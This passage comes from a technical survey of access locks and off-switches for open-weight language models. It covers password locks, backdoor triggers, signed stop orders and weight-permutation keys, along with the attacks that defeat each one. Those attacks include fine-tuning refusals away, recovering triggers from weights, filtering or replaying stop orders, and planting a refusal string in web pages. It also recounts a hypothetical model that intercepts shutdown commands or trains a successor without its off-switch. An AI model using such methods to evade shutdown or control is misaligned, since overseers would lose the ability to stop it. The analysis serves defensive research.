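The small number of demonstrations needed is the best evidence that the model had the ability all along. One worked solution can't teach a model to solve thousands of different programming problems, but it can show the model which of its existing behaviours to use. Two other findings support this conclusion. Unlocking also spread across subjects and passwords, and when Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own poor answers, performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though this training should have reinforced the lock.

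Africa and Holmes came close to creating a password that nobody can enter. They tied the unwanted behaviour to a new token outside the normal vocabulary, then deleted the token's entries from the model before deployment so that no typed text could produce it. On their sports and finance tasks, none of 21 kinds of typed prompt substantially restored the behaviour. They then gave an attacker the weights and used an automated search to find prompts that might restore it. The search recovered the behaviour almost as fully as a plain English trigger would have on one of three models, about half as fully on another, and not at all on the third. It changed only the prompt, which is the weakest attack available to someone who holds a copy of the weights. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour behind inputs that are hard to reach rather than deleting it.

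A prompt password could give vetted laboratories access to Model V's virology knowledge, but something else would have to make the refusal hard to remove. This is difficult because the developer has to keep that knowledge available to password holders without letting a short fine-tuning run recover it. The alternative is to apply the key to the weights, so that the model as published doesn't compute the guarded answers.

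### Leaked and shared passwords

A password can also leak without any attack on the model. Everyone who uses it has to type it, store it or build it into software, and Liu and colleagues warn that a leak would give outsiders access to the privileged knowledge. Their design has one fixed key and two levels of access, so one careless customer could expose everything the key protects.

Products built on an unlocked model are a likely source of leaks. If a company puts the key in the system prompt, where SudoLM expects it, the product's users can try to get the model to reveal it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked every secret embedded in their prompts with only their default protections. The only defence that held was a separate program that searched each response for the secret before delivering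 it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits this case well because the company running it also wants to keep the key secret.

Su and colleagues argue that a leaked wake word does limited damage, because anyone offering the stolen model as a service would have to address it by its owner's name. This is unconvincing, because the service could add the wake word to each prompt automatically and its customers would never see it.

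Hosted services have better remedies. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest deleting the password from unauthorised users' requests before the model sees them. Locket and *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to SudoLM, give customers no secret to pass on. In sudoLLM, the provider checks who the user is and has a small model rephrase the question with one of two slight biases in word choice. The main model has learned to answer sensitive questions that carry one bias and refuse those that carry the other. All these remedies need a server between the user and the model, so they don't work against a copy holder, who can run the model directly.

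Giving each laboratory its own password might reveal who leaked one, but the leaked password would still work in every downloaded copy. Separate passwords could also weaken the lock. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a separate password for each subject, their models performed better without the password and worse with it. They did not test separate passwords for the same subject, so this is only weak evidence.

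Customers can also undo the lock without revealing the password. If an authorised user posts a handful of full answers, someone with a copy of the model could have enough to fine-tune the refusal away, since the locked models needed so few demonstrations. The key holder would have to guard the model's answers as carefully as the password, which would be hard for a laboratory that wants to publish its work.

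## Off-switches triggered by a secret input

An off-switch reverses the password lock, so the model answers normally until a secret input makes it stop. *Theory and AI Alignment*, which the computer scientist Aaronson based on an October 2025 talk, gives the example of a hidden failsafe. If a model ever turned against people, someone could give it a secret command that would make it shut itself off.

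To build an off-switch, a developer can train the model to recognise a phrase or add a cryptographic check to the network. Training is easier, but the phrase is hard to keep secret. A cryptographic check solves that problem but leaves several others, mostly because anyone with a copy of the model controls its input.

### Training a model to stop on a phrase

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains learned triggers with a small example. The trainer fine-tunes a model to answer simple questions correctly, such as the capital of Peru, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the examples, the trainer puts a short phrase before the question and changes the target answer to the one the user suggested. If the backdoor works, the model follows the wrong suggestion on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase, while its accuracy on other prompts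 stays at about 88%.

For an off-switch, the target after the phrase is a short notice or an immediate end to the response. The loss resembles the one for a password lock:

L = − Σ log p(usual answer | x) − Σ log p(stop | t + x) − Σ log p(usual answer | t′ + x)

Here x is an ordinary prompt, t is the trigger and t′ is a near miss, such as the same words in another order. The third term matters more than it does for a password, because a near miss wrongly accepted as the trigger would stop somebody's product. The developer should also vary the position of the trigger, since a real stop order might arrive midway through a long conversation.

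This loss gives the off-switch one advantage over the password lock, which a copy holder can remove without knowing the password. The direct way to remove an off-switch is to train the model to answer normally after the trigger t, which requires knowing t. The size of this advantage depends on how well t stays hidden and on whether other training removes the off-switch by accident.

### Where a learned trigger sits in the network

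The best evidence on how a learned trigger works inside a model comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English language models. Its developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training so that researchers could study them. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran each model on English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake Latin phrase of equal length. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other, one piece at a time, to measure how much each piece contributed to the switch.

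The models detected the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. Of the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that mattered most for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German text. Chance would produce almost no overlap. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but barely affected French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues warn that simply removing such heads could damage a model's general abilities.

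*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter version. It found that after the early layers assemble the trigger, the signal travels through the network in a subspace that the model's normal language processing doesn't use. This result and that of Lasnier and colleagues can both be true, although they appear to conflict. The shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues single out for French in this model are in layers 27 and 30, long after the trigger has formed, so the signal may travel separately and join normal language processing near the end.

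If an off-switch's trigger uses the same heads that normally end a response, an attacker who removes them will harm the model. But the attacker could target the separate route instead, perhaps with little damage to the model. In both studies, finding that route required knowing the real trigger, which someone with a copy of the model wouldn't know at first. It is also uncertain whether other behaviours work the way language switching does, and Lasnier and colleagues leave that question open for harmful backdoors.

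### A secret prefix that restores refusal

Developers have also used a learned trigger to restore refusals after fine-tuning. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, where a customer can upload harmful examples and train the refusals away. The company adds a few safety examples to the customer's data, each consisting of a harmful question, a refusal, and a secret prefix of 150 random tokens at the start of the system prompt. When the customer later uses the model, the company silently puts the prefix in front of every request.

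The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples and counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker:

| Llama 2 model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.27% |
| After the attack, no defence | 94.91% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples added | 34.91% |
| With 11 prefixed safety examples, prefix present in use | 3.64% |
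| The same model, prefix absent in use | 26.18% |

The last two rows show that the model had linked refusal to the prefix. Random tokens also worked better than a readable prompt of about the same length, which left the attack success rate above 7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that random text stands out and is easier for a model to learn as a trigger. The defence was weaker on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it cut the rate from 75.64% to 14.91%.

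The experiment didn't test whether the trigger survives fine-tuning by someone who holds a copy of the weights. The company added the safety examples to the attacker's own training run, whereas a copy holder trains the model alone and would leave them out. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method could work earlier, when a developer first trains a model to be safe. The prefix also has to accompany every request, and someone who wants harmful answers won't supply it. The method could still suit a hosting company that fine-tunes open-weight models for its customers.

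### A trigger that anyone can use

A learned trigger stays secret only until someone uses it. It reaches the model as ordinary text, so the person running that copy can log it and then use it to switch off every other copy.

Publishing the phrase has the same effect, as happened with Anthropic's hosted Claude models. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for software developers, gave a test string that made the service refuse, so that developers could check that their products coped when a safety filter cut off a response. Anyone could use the string without having to prove anything.

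Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that an outsider could put the string in a support ticket, web page, log file or shared chat, and any Claude-based product that read it would stop responding. Products that stored and replayed their conversations would keep failing until someone deleted the string. In *Blocking Claude*, aphyr describes embedding the string in web pages to make Claude end conversations in which it read them. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on a blog in the voice of an AI agent, reports that someone posted the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page and that every scheduled session that fetched the page then stopped. This single account is unconfirmed, but it fits what the other two describe.

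By May 2026 Anthropic had changed the service so that the string no longer had this effect, according to Frichette. A developer could not make the same fix to weights it had already released.

### Reading the trigger out of the weights

People who hold a copy of the weights may be able to find the secret trigger without waiting for it to leak. Models memorise some of their training examples, including those that plant a backdoor, and Microsoft has built a scanner that exploits this. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract memorised examples, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks these candidates by how they affect the model's outputs and attention. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models with a backdoor that made them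 write insecure code, which can take many forms, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

A stop order is a fixed-output backdoor, the kind the scanner did well on, which is a serious problem for learned off-switches. A copy holder who recovers the trigger phrase can fine-tune the off-switch out of their own copy and use the phrase to stop everyone else's. The control may therefore fail the unforgeability requirement before the developer ever uses it.

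Microsoft tested the scanner only on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and it may miss triggers that vary with context or that the model has been trained to respond to only in their exact form. *ToxScreen* (2026) also recovered triggers with the access a defender would realistically have, but leaves open whether this works for triggers that a few tokens can't describe. It found that planting a backdoor changed models in unexpected ways, including their behaviour on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Searching for the backdoor as a direction in the model's internal representations did not work.

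A developer might therefore try a less obvious trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) notes earlier attacks triggered by writing style or sentence structure instead of particular words. Such triggers would be harder to recover as a phrase, but ordinary users write in many styles, and some would stop the model by accident. A long random string is much safer for an off-switch that must not go off by mistake in hundreds of thousands of conversations.

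### Signed stop orders

If the trigger is a digital signature, the developer can publish everything about it except the signing key. Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler check, which divides the bits of an input into n groups and tests whether the number of ones in each group is odd or even, as a secret pattern requires. A random input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so accidental triggering is rare. But anyone who inspects the network can see the pattern, and someone who sees enough triggered inputs can work it out.

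Replacing the pattern with a signature scheme removes both weaknesses. Adapted to a stop order, it works as follows:

1. *Key generation.* The developer runs Gen, which produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk. The developer builds vk into the model and keeps sk offline.
2. *Signing.* To stop the model, the key holder writes a message m, for example "stop" with the name of the release, and computes the signature σ = Sign(sk, m). The order is the pair (m, σ).
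3. *Verification.* A checker inside the network looks for such a pair in the input and computes Verify(vk, m, σ). If the result is "accept", the checker takes over the output. Otherwise the original model's output passes through unchanged.

In symbols, M*(x) = "stop" if x contains a pair that verifies, and M*(x) = M(x) otherwise.

Orders are non-replicable because producing a new valid one requires forging a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible. Seeing old orders doesn't help, because an attacker could always generate their own key pair, put that verification key in the model and sign as many practice orders as they liked. The guarantee is only that seeing valid orders gives an outsider no extra power. Other inputs can still make a language model stop. For example, users can already get a refusal by asking for something harmful, and adding a signature scheme doesn't prevent this.

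A neural network can carry out the check because networks can reproduce any circuit of logical operations. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the checker needs only four layers for certain signatures based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), so it can run beside a deep model without making it deeper. Someone has to construct these layers deliberately, since there is no reason to expect fine-tuning on examples to produce a signature algorithm. Ngo and colleagues implemented the design for image classifiers, with the message and signature hidden in the pixels. They add that the design can use signature schemes that resist quantum computers. This resistance is worth having in a released model because the developer can never replace the verification key in existing copies.

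### Guessing a phrase and guessing a key

If the developer picks three words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible phrases, or about 47 bits. Anyone with a copy of the weights can test these phrases on their own machine without being observed.

Model V, the invented 8-billion-parameter model in the worked specification, needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. If each word is one token, a three-word phrase takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 = 4.8 × 10¹⁰ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and $2 an hour, trying every phrase would cost about $8 million, or around a third of that if the attacker reuses the computation for phrases with the same opening words. This is far above the specification's $50,000 limit, but it assumes that the words are chosen at random. If the developer chooses a memorable phrase from 2,000 common words,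 there are only 8 billion possibilities, and trying them all costs about $500.

A 128-bit secret has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A billion of the same processors would need more than 10¹⁷ years to try them all, so guessing is no longer the weak point. Nine random tokens from the same vocabulary can encode such a secret. A typical signature is 512 bits, or about 33 random tokens.

Another option, between a fixed phrase and a signature, is for the developer to store only a hash of the secret, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The model hashes what it receives and compares the result with the stored hash.

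| Trigger | Cost of guessing | What a copy holder can get from the file | After one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random words, learned | Up to about $8 million | Possibly the phrase | Anyone who saw it can stop any copy |
| 128-bit secret, learned | Out of reach | Possibly the secret | Anyone who saw it can stop any copy |
| 128-bit secret, checked against a hash | Out of reach | The hash, which doesn't reveal the secret | Anyone who saw it can stop any copy |
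| Signed order | Out of reach | The verification key, which is public anyway | Anyone who saw it can repeat that order, but can't write a new one |

A hash is enough if the developer expects to use the switch once, to stop every copy for good. A signature is worth the extra complexity if the key holder may need to issue several orders, for example to stop one deployment and later another.

### Fine-tuning leaves the checker alone, but an editor can delete it

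Ordinary fine-tuning tends to wear away a learned behaviour, but Goldwasser and colleagues show why a signature checker should last longer. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. Without the signing key, nobody can produce training data that contains a new valid order, so the checker's output stays at "reject" throughout training. If the checker uses units that switch sharply between off and on, a small change in one of its weights doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the weight as it was.

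They then prove, more generally, that any network can be made immune to gradient descent. The construction runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote. Altering any single weight can affect at most one vote, so the output doesn't change, every gradient is zero, and training makes no progress on any task.

The general version would be a poor choice for open weights. It roughly triples the model's size and prevents a hospital from adapting the model, and an attacker can keep one of the three copies and remove the vote. Protecting only the checker avoids the first two problems, but the proof still covers only changes that follow the gradient. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, and compression rounds them, so a developer would have to test whether the checker still works after both.

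Someone who edits the file by hand can still delete the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the lattice-based version looks more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that it is hidden. Special training can make learned behaviours harder to remove, but the network did not learn this checker.

### Getting the order to the model

Suppose the checker is intact. The stop order still has to reach it, and the host, meaning whoever runs the copy, controls every input.

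Hosts can block a shutdown order by filtering the model's inputs. Frichette advises companies to remove Anthropic's test string from anything they pass to the model, and the same kind of filter would block a genuine order. If orders are signed, the host can filter them exactly by copying the public verification key out of the model file, checking each incoming message, and dropping the ones that verify. A cruder filter that discards long random-looking strings would probably work nearly as well.

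An offline copy never receives the order. Copies connected to the internet are easier to reach, and the test string suggests that the key holder could publish a signed order on web pages that AI agents often read. This would probably be unreliable, because aphyr found that Claude often read stored versions of pages instead of fetching them afresh. It would also make the order available to everyone.

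That makes replay easy. Strangers who replay an order are helping if the developer wants every copy to stop for good, but they do harm if the order was meant for one deployment. The usual remedy is to number the orders and reject any number that has been used before, but a model's weights don't change while it runs, so it can't keep a record of used numbers. The signed message could instead name a deployment, and the host could put that name in the system prompt, so that the order would have no effect elsewhere. This protects honest hosts from replay, but a dishonest host can evade even the original order by supplying a false name.

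The lack of memory also limits a successful order to one conversation, because a language model starts each conversation from the same weights with only the current text as input. Anthropic told developers to remove the refused turn before continuing, because the refusals would otherwise go on. This is sensible advice for a product that reads a malicious string, but it also lets a host ignore a stop order by deleting the message and starting again. A service running 1,000 conversations at once would need 1,000 deliveries, and then more for every conversation that followed.

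A stop can be permanent only if something outside the weights records it, such as a switch in the chip or a server that the host can't control. Without one, a signed off-switch works mainly on hosts who are willing to pass the order to the model. That might still be useful, for example when a developer discovers a dangerous fault and most companies running the model want to stop, although those companies could also turn off their machines.

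### What obfuscation would add

The signature design leaves the checker visible to anyone with the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect even with the full weights, but only for certain simple networks. In the main example, the first layer is a set of random numbers that training never changes. The builder draws them from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret to any input then flips the network's answer.

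In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this version with standard scientific software. They ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no difference from a clean model, but they did not test the mathematical assumption behind the proof. Aaronson says other researchers have raised technical issues with the 2022 paper, and that further work is needed to clarify them.

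This backdoor would make a bad off-switch because it is replicable. The secret is the difference between a triggered input and the original, so a single example reveals it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with the weights.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* shows how to plant an undetectable backdoor in a network that has gone through program obfuscation. The developer converts the network into a circuit of logical operations, adds the backdoor, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network. The scrambling guarantees indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart.

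A backdoored circuit and a clean one do not give the same outputs, so the proof needs another step. The added check requires both a valid signature and a secret seed. It runs part of the input through a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a longer string that looks random, and compares the result with a stored string. In the backdoored model, the stored string comes from a real seed. If it were truly random instead, almost certainly no seed would produce it, so the check could never pass and the circuit would behave exactly like the clean one. Nobody can feasibly tell a pseudorandom string from a random one, and obfuscation hides the remaining difference, so the backdoored and clean models look alike.

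For an off-switch, the attraction is that a copy holder could no longer see where the checker is and cut it out. They also couldn't copy the verification key into a filter. But several things stand in the way:

- The constructions are, in the paper's own words, "purely theoretical". Nobody has shown how to obfuscate a network with billions of parameters and still run it at a reasonable speed.
- The version for language models leaves out the signature. Text has no obvious equivalent of the unimportant bits in which the classifier version hides it, and the paper leaves non-replicability for language models to future work. This may be less of an obstacle for a stop order, since a developer who doesn't mind the order being visible could reserve a fixed format for the message and signature.
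- Obfuscation would prevent people from reusing parts of the model for other tasks, which the paper counts as a benefit for companies protecting their property. For an open-weight release it is a heavy cost.
- The proof concerns detection, and a developer who announces the off-switch has no need to hide that it exists. The developer needs it to be hard to remove, which is a different property.

### Removing a switch without finding it

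An attacker can disable a backdoor without locating it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one method for classifiers, which is to add random noise to the input several times and average the answers. A signature fails if a single bit changes, so the noise breaks it but mostly preserves the classifier's usual answer. The builder can use error-correcting codes to make the trigger tolerate some noise, and the attacker can respond by adding more until ordinary performance suffers. For text, the attacker could similarly have a small model rephrase every prompt, which would break almost any signature but reduce accuracy somewhat where exact wording matters.

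*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) later turned this idea into proofs, showing how to remove or weaken even undetectable backdoors using only the model's inputs and outputs. Its techniques draw on random self-reducibility, which lets someone work out the answer to a particular question from the answers to random ones. For a linear function, for example, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), so someone who wants f(x) can pick a random r and ask the model for the two values on the right. Neither input looks like x, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. The approach depends on the true answers having this kind of structure. Most of what people ask a language model has no known structure of this kind, so these proofs do not yet threaten an off-switch in one.

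There are more immediate methods for removing learned triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a form of adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. It trains a model to behave well while its internal activations are disturbed. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) proposes using unlearning to remove unknown triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* relies on internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. These methods are meant to counter malicious backdoors, but anyone with a copy of the weights could use them against a protective one. The advantage in the training loss, that stripping the off-switch directly requires the trigger, is therefore smaller than it first appears.

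Some ways of defeating an off-switch leave the network itself unchanged. Aaronson imagines a model that surrounds itself with code to intercept shutdown commands, or trains a successor that lacks the hidden command. A person with a copy of the weights could do either. Aaronson therefore asks how to define an "unremovable" backdoor, perhaps as one that a model can remove only by also losing desired capabilities. A signature checker beside the network doesn't meet this definition, because deleting it leaves the model's capabilities intact. The key would have to be entangled with the weights that produce those capabilities.

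## Keys that rearrange or complete the weights

A key can change the weights themselves, so that an authorised user runs a different network from everyone else, whereas a password changes only the model's input. Some keys rearrange values already in the file, while others supply values that the developer left out or scrambled.

Such a key is useful only for unlocking, because whoever runs a copy has to apply it, and nobody would apply a key that stops their own copy. These designs are therefore an alternative to the password lock but are of little use as an off-switch.

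### One file with two arrangements

The most developed design is the Tiered Language Model, which El Feghali and colleagues introduced in June 2026. The released file runs as an ordinary language model. The key is a list of swaps among its weights, and anyone who makes those swaps gets a second model with additional abilities.

Each swap exchanges either two attention heads or two feed-forward neurons from different layers. The feed-forward part of a layer processes each position in the text separately. A neuron moves together with its input and output weights. Swaps change where the weights are in the network but not their values.

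Let θ be all the weights, S the weights that the key permutes, and R the rest. In the main experiments, S is about 5% of θ. The public arrangement is θ as published, and the keyed arrangement is θ with S permuted and R unchanged.

A developer can't add such a key to a finished model, because each layer depends on the exact position of the components in the others. The model has to learn both arrangements from the start. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped components covering 5% of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%.

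### Training both arrangements

Training has two stages. In the first, both arrangements learn from the same public text. Let ℓ_pub(x) be the prediction error of the public arrangement on a text x, and ℓ_K(x) that of the keyed arrangement. The two groups of weights follow different gradients:

gradient for S = E[ ∇ℓ_K(x) ]

gradient for R = E[ ½ ∇ℓ_pub(x) + ½ ∇ℓ_K(x) ]

E is the average over the training text. Training changes the weights in S only to suit the keyed arrangement. The public arrangement still contains these weights, but in the wrong places, and its error has no effect on them. Training can reduce that error only by changing R, so the public arrangement comes to rely on S as little as possible.

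In the second stage, the developer freezes R and trains S on private data, with the model in its keyed arrangement. The loss is

L(S) = E_private[ ℓ_K(x) ] + β · E_public[ KL( p₀(x) ‖ p_pub(x) ) ]

The first term trains the keyed arrangement on the private material. Changing S also changes the public arrangement's predictions, and the second term limits that change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the public arrangement's current predicted probabilities, p_pub, are from those before this stage, p₀. The constant β was 0.1.

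Both arrangements learn from the public text, so the public model also learns any hazardous material in it. The developer has to keep that material out of the first stage and add it only in the second.

Training both arrangements at every step would double the computation needed for pretraining. But the keyed arrangement did almost as well when trained only on every twentieth step, which adds about 5%. The public arrangement also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error, bringing the total increase to roughly 11%. For Model V, the invented virology model that costs $1 million to train, that would add $110,000, if the figures hold for a model more than ten times larger than any that El Feghali and colleagues trained.

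### What the key unlocked

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web text. Models this small can't do anything dangerous, so the team used three harmless stand-ins for the private material:

- Spanish. After the larger model trained on 4 billion tokens of Spanish, the keyed arrangement predicted Spanish much better and English as well as before. The public arrangement showed no improvement in Spanish.
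- Following instructions. The keyed arrangement's win rate on a standard test, with another model as judge, rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 training steps. The public arrangement ended at about 15%.
- Facts. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The keyed arrangement recalled everything and the public one nothing.

The calculated minimum size of a key for the 180-million-parameter model is 5.85 KiB. The team's actual key files are larger because they list every swap. An adapter that learned Spanish equally well took 3 MiB. Applying the key took about a millisecond on this model and about 41 milliseconds on a model with 30 billion parameters.

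One file can also provide several levels of access. The team gave a 180-million-parameter model three keys, each moving a different 5% of the weights, and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. A user at the second level applies the first two keys and gets German and Turkish. The model's performance in its public arrangement barely changed.

### Three attacks on the key

All three attack tests targeted the model that had memorised the biographies, and the third also covered models trained on other languages.

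The first attacker had half of the biographies but no key, and fine-tuned the public arrangement on them. If the other half had been easy to recover, the model should then have recalled some of it, but it recalled none, even after 100 passes through the data. For comparison, the team ran the same attack on an ordinary model and on a tiered model that had not yet learned any biographies. All three models memorised the first half at about the same speed and recalled none of the second.

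The second attacker knew part of the key. For each fraction of the key, the team applied 100 random subsets of the swaps. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps.

The third attacker tried to identify the components that the key moves. The private training had left many of the keyed neurons with unusually small weights, and picking the smallest components identified the keyed ones with an F1 score of about 54%. F1 combines the share of picks that were right with the share of keyed components found. The test gave this attacker the number of keyed components and how the key groups them. Even a perfect score would not reveal which components swap with each other. The same attack scored 52% on a small model trained on Spanish. In the model with three keys, the best attack that covered both neurons and attention heads scored 41%.

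### Facts are the easy case

The tiered model's zero on the first test is evidence that the public arrangement couldn't reach the hidden facts, because an earlier version of the test did recover such facts from other models. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied that version to models that had supposedly unlearned certain facts. They fine-tuned each model on some of the removed facts and then asked about others that could not be guessed from the first set. This recovered 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning.

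But the biographies are independent of one another. Knowing that one invented person is a doctor who earns $83,472 doesn't help predict the next person's salary, so training on half of the biographies could not teach the model the other half. The attack could succeed only by recovering information the model had already stored.

A skill is different because a model can learn it from other examples. Someone who wants the public model to handle Spanish can train it on other Spanish text instead of recovering the hidden Spanish. The team's own comparison suggests this would work well: an ordinary 180-million-parameter model with no key, fine-tuned on 2 billion tokens of Spanish, ended up about as good at Spanish as the keyed arrangement of a tiered model. A run of this size took about two and a half hours on eight processors, or $40 at the $2 per processor-hour assumed for Model V.

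Training a model to comply is probably even easier. The keyed arrangement learned to follow instructions in 500 training steps on a public data set. If a model's two arrangements differed only in that one refuses and the other answers, someone with a copy could ignore the key and train the refusal away, as with a password lock.

So the key protects information that attackers can't get elsewhere, such as a laboratory's unpublished results. For a skill, the key at most forces attackers to collect examples and train on them. Hazardous virology presumably involves both information and skill, and the biography test provides little evidence about the skill.

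A better test for skills would count how many examples the public arrangement needs to learn Spanish and how many a similar model needs if it has never seen any Spanish. If the tiered model learned faster, the hidden skill would be leaking. Adi and colleagues set the same standard for persistent backdoors, requiring that having the marked model save the attacker no time. The biography experiment made this comparison and the tiered model passed. El Feghali and colleagues report no fine-tuning attack on the public arrangement for Spanish or instruction-following.

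### How hard is the permutation to find?

A key that takes at least 5.85 KiB to write down has about 2^48,000 possible values, too many for anyone to try them all. But that doesn't protect the key if an attacker can tell when guesses are getting closer. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a puzzle in which someone had shuffled the 96 layers of a network. Given the layers and the training data, Park recovered the exact order out of about 10^122 possibilities, because training leaves a recognisable pattern in layers that belong together, and because the error falls as the order improves.

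The partial-key test is somewhat reassuring on this point, since recall did not improve until the key was almost complete. But recall of exact facts is a coarse measure. The keyed arrangement is also good at ordinary English, so an attacker could score a partly guessed key more finely by its prediction error on public text, without any private data. It is not known whether that error falls gradually as correct swaps accumulate, and the design's security may depend on this. El Feghali and colleagues list structured searches and analysis of the model's activations among the attacks they did not try. They offer no proof of security and warn against treating their partial-key result as a guarantee.

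Related locks have a discouraging record. *TransLinkGuard* (2024) reorders the rows of a model's weight matrices so that the model computes correctly only when secure hardware in the device reorders the inputs to match. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that several published locks that permute, rescale or partly mask weights share a weakness. These locks protect private versions of public models, so an attacker can match the disguised weights against the public original. The researchers used this attack to produce close substitutes for the protected models.

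It doesn't carry over directly to a Tiered Language Model, which has no public original because the developer trains it from scratch. But the developer could create one by accident. The second stage changes only S, so if the developer published the model from between the stages, anyone could subtract one file from the other and see exactly which components the key moves. A later release with further private training under the same key would reveal the same information.

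The small scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. The larger model has less than a tenth of Model V's parameters, and El Feghali and colleagues say that in bigger models the two arrangements might interfere with each other differently or leak in new ways. The three tests also don't cover honest users who fine-tune the public model before they get the key. If a hospital fine-tuned the public model on its own notes and obtained the key a year later, the swaps might no longer produce a working model.

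### Keys that hold the missing values

Another kind of key restores the correct values of parameters that the developer has made wrong in the published file. In *AdvParams* (2021), the developer changes a very small number of carefully chosen parameters in a finished network, enough to make its predictions wrong. The key records the location and size of each change, and applying it reverses them. The method requires no retraining, so it is far easier to adopt than a tiered model.

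The weakness of such locks is fine-tuning, which can repair the damage without the key. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, tried to solve this with a method called AdaLoc. They define the key as a set of positions and values,

κ = { (i, vᵢ) : i ∈ S }

where S now contains the 5% of neurons or filters in each layer with the largest weights. To lock the model, the developer sets every parameter in S to zero. To unlock it, the user writes each value vᵢ back in position i. The positions aren't secret, since anyone can see where the zeros are, so the protection rests entirely on the values.

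To adapt the model to a new task, the owner trains only the parameters in S and freezes the rest. Authorised users then receive new values for those parameters instead of a whole new model. The locked file doesn't change, so it stays locked. The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly on most tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network reached 88.88% accuracy this way and 87.35% with ordinary fine-tuning.

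Wang and colleagues also locked a network with each of three older methods and with AdaLoc, then adapted it to new sets of pictures. With the older methods, adaptation changed weights throughout the network, which learned to work without the key and reached 76% to 93% accuracy while locked. With AdaLoc, the network's locked accuracy stayed at chance.

This comparison concerns updates by an owner who follows the rule. A copy holder has no reason to leave the other 95% of the weights alone. In a separate test, an attacker fine-tuned the locked network on up to 20% of the original type of data:

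| Picture set | With the key | Attacker, without the key | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.60% | 28.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.26% | 26.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.88% | 6.1% | 1% |

The lock held up fairly well against an attacker with limited data, but Wang and colleagues report no such limit for the comparison in which the older locks failed. They also did not test attackers who exploit the rule for choosing S. All their networks classify pictures or text, and they say that models that generate text may behave differently.

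When a lock of this kind is applied to a public model, a simpler attack is to copy the missing values from the original. This restores everything the original could do, so the lock protects only what the owner added afterwards.

The bigger problem for an open-weight release is that these locks disable the whole model. Without the key, a copy holder gets a network whose outputs are no better than guesses, so the hospital would have no working model to adapt. The key is also large, at about 800 MB for Model V (5% of the parameters, or 400 million values at two bytes each). The design suits a company that licenses a model to paying customers much better than one that wants the public to use it.

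### Encrypting the parameters

A developer can also scramble every parameter and keep the key short. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, derive a separate key kᵢ for each parameter wᵢ from one master key, and publish

wᵢ′ = Sbox[ wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ ]

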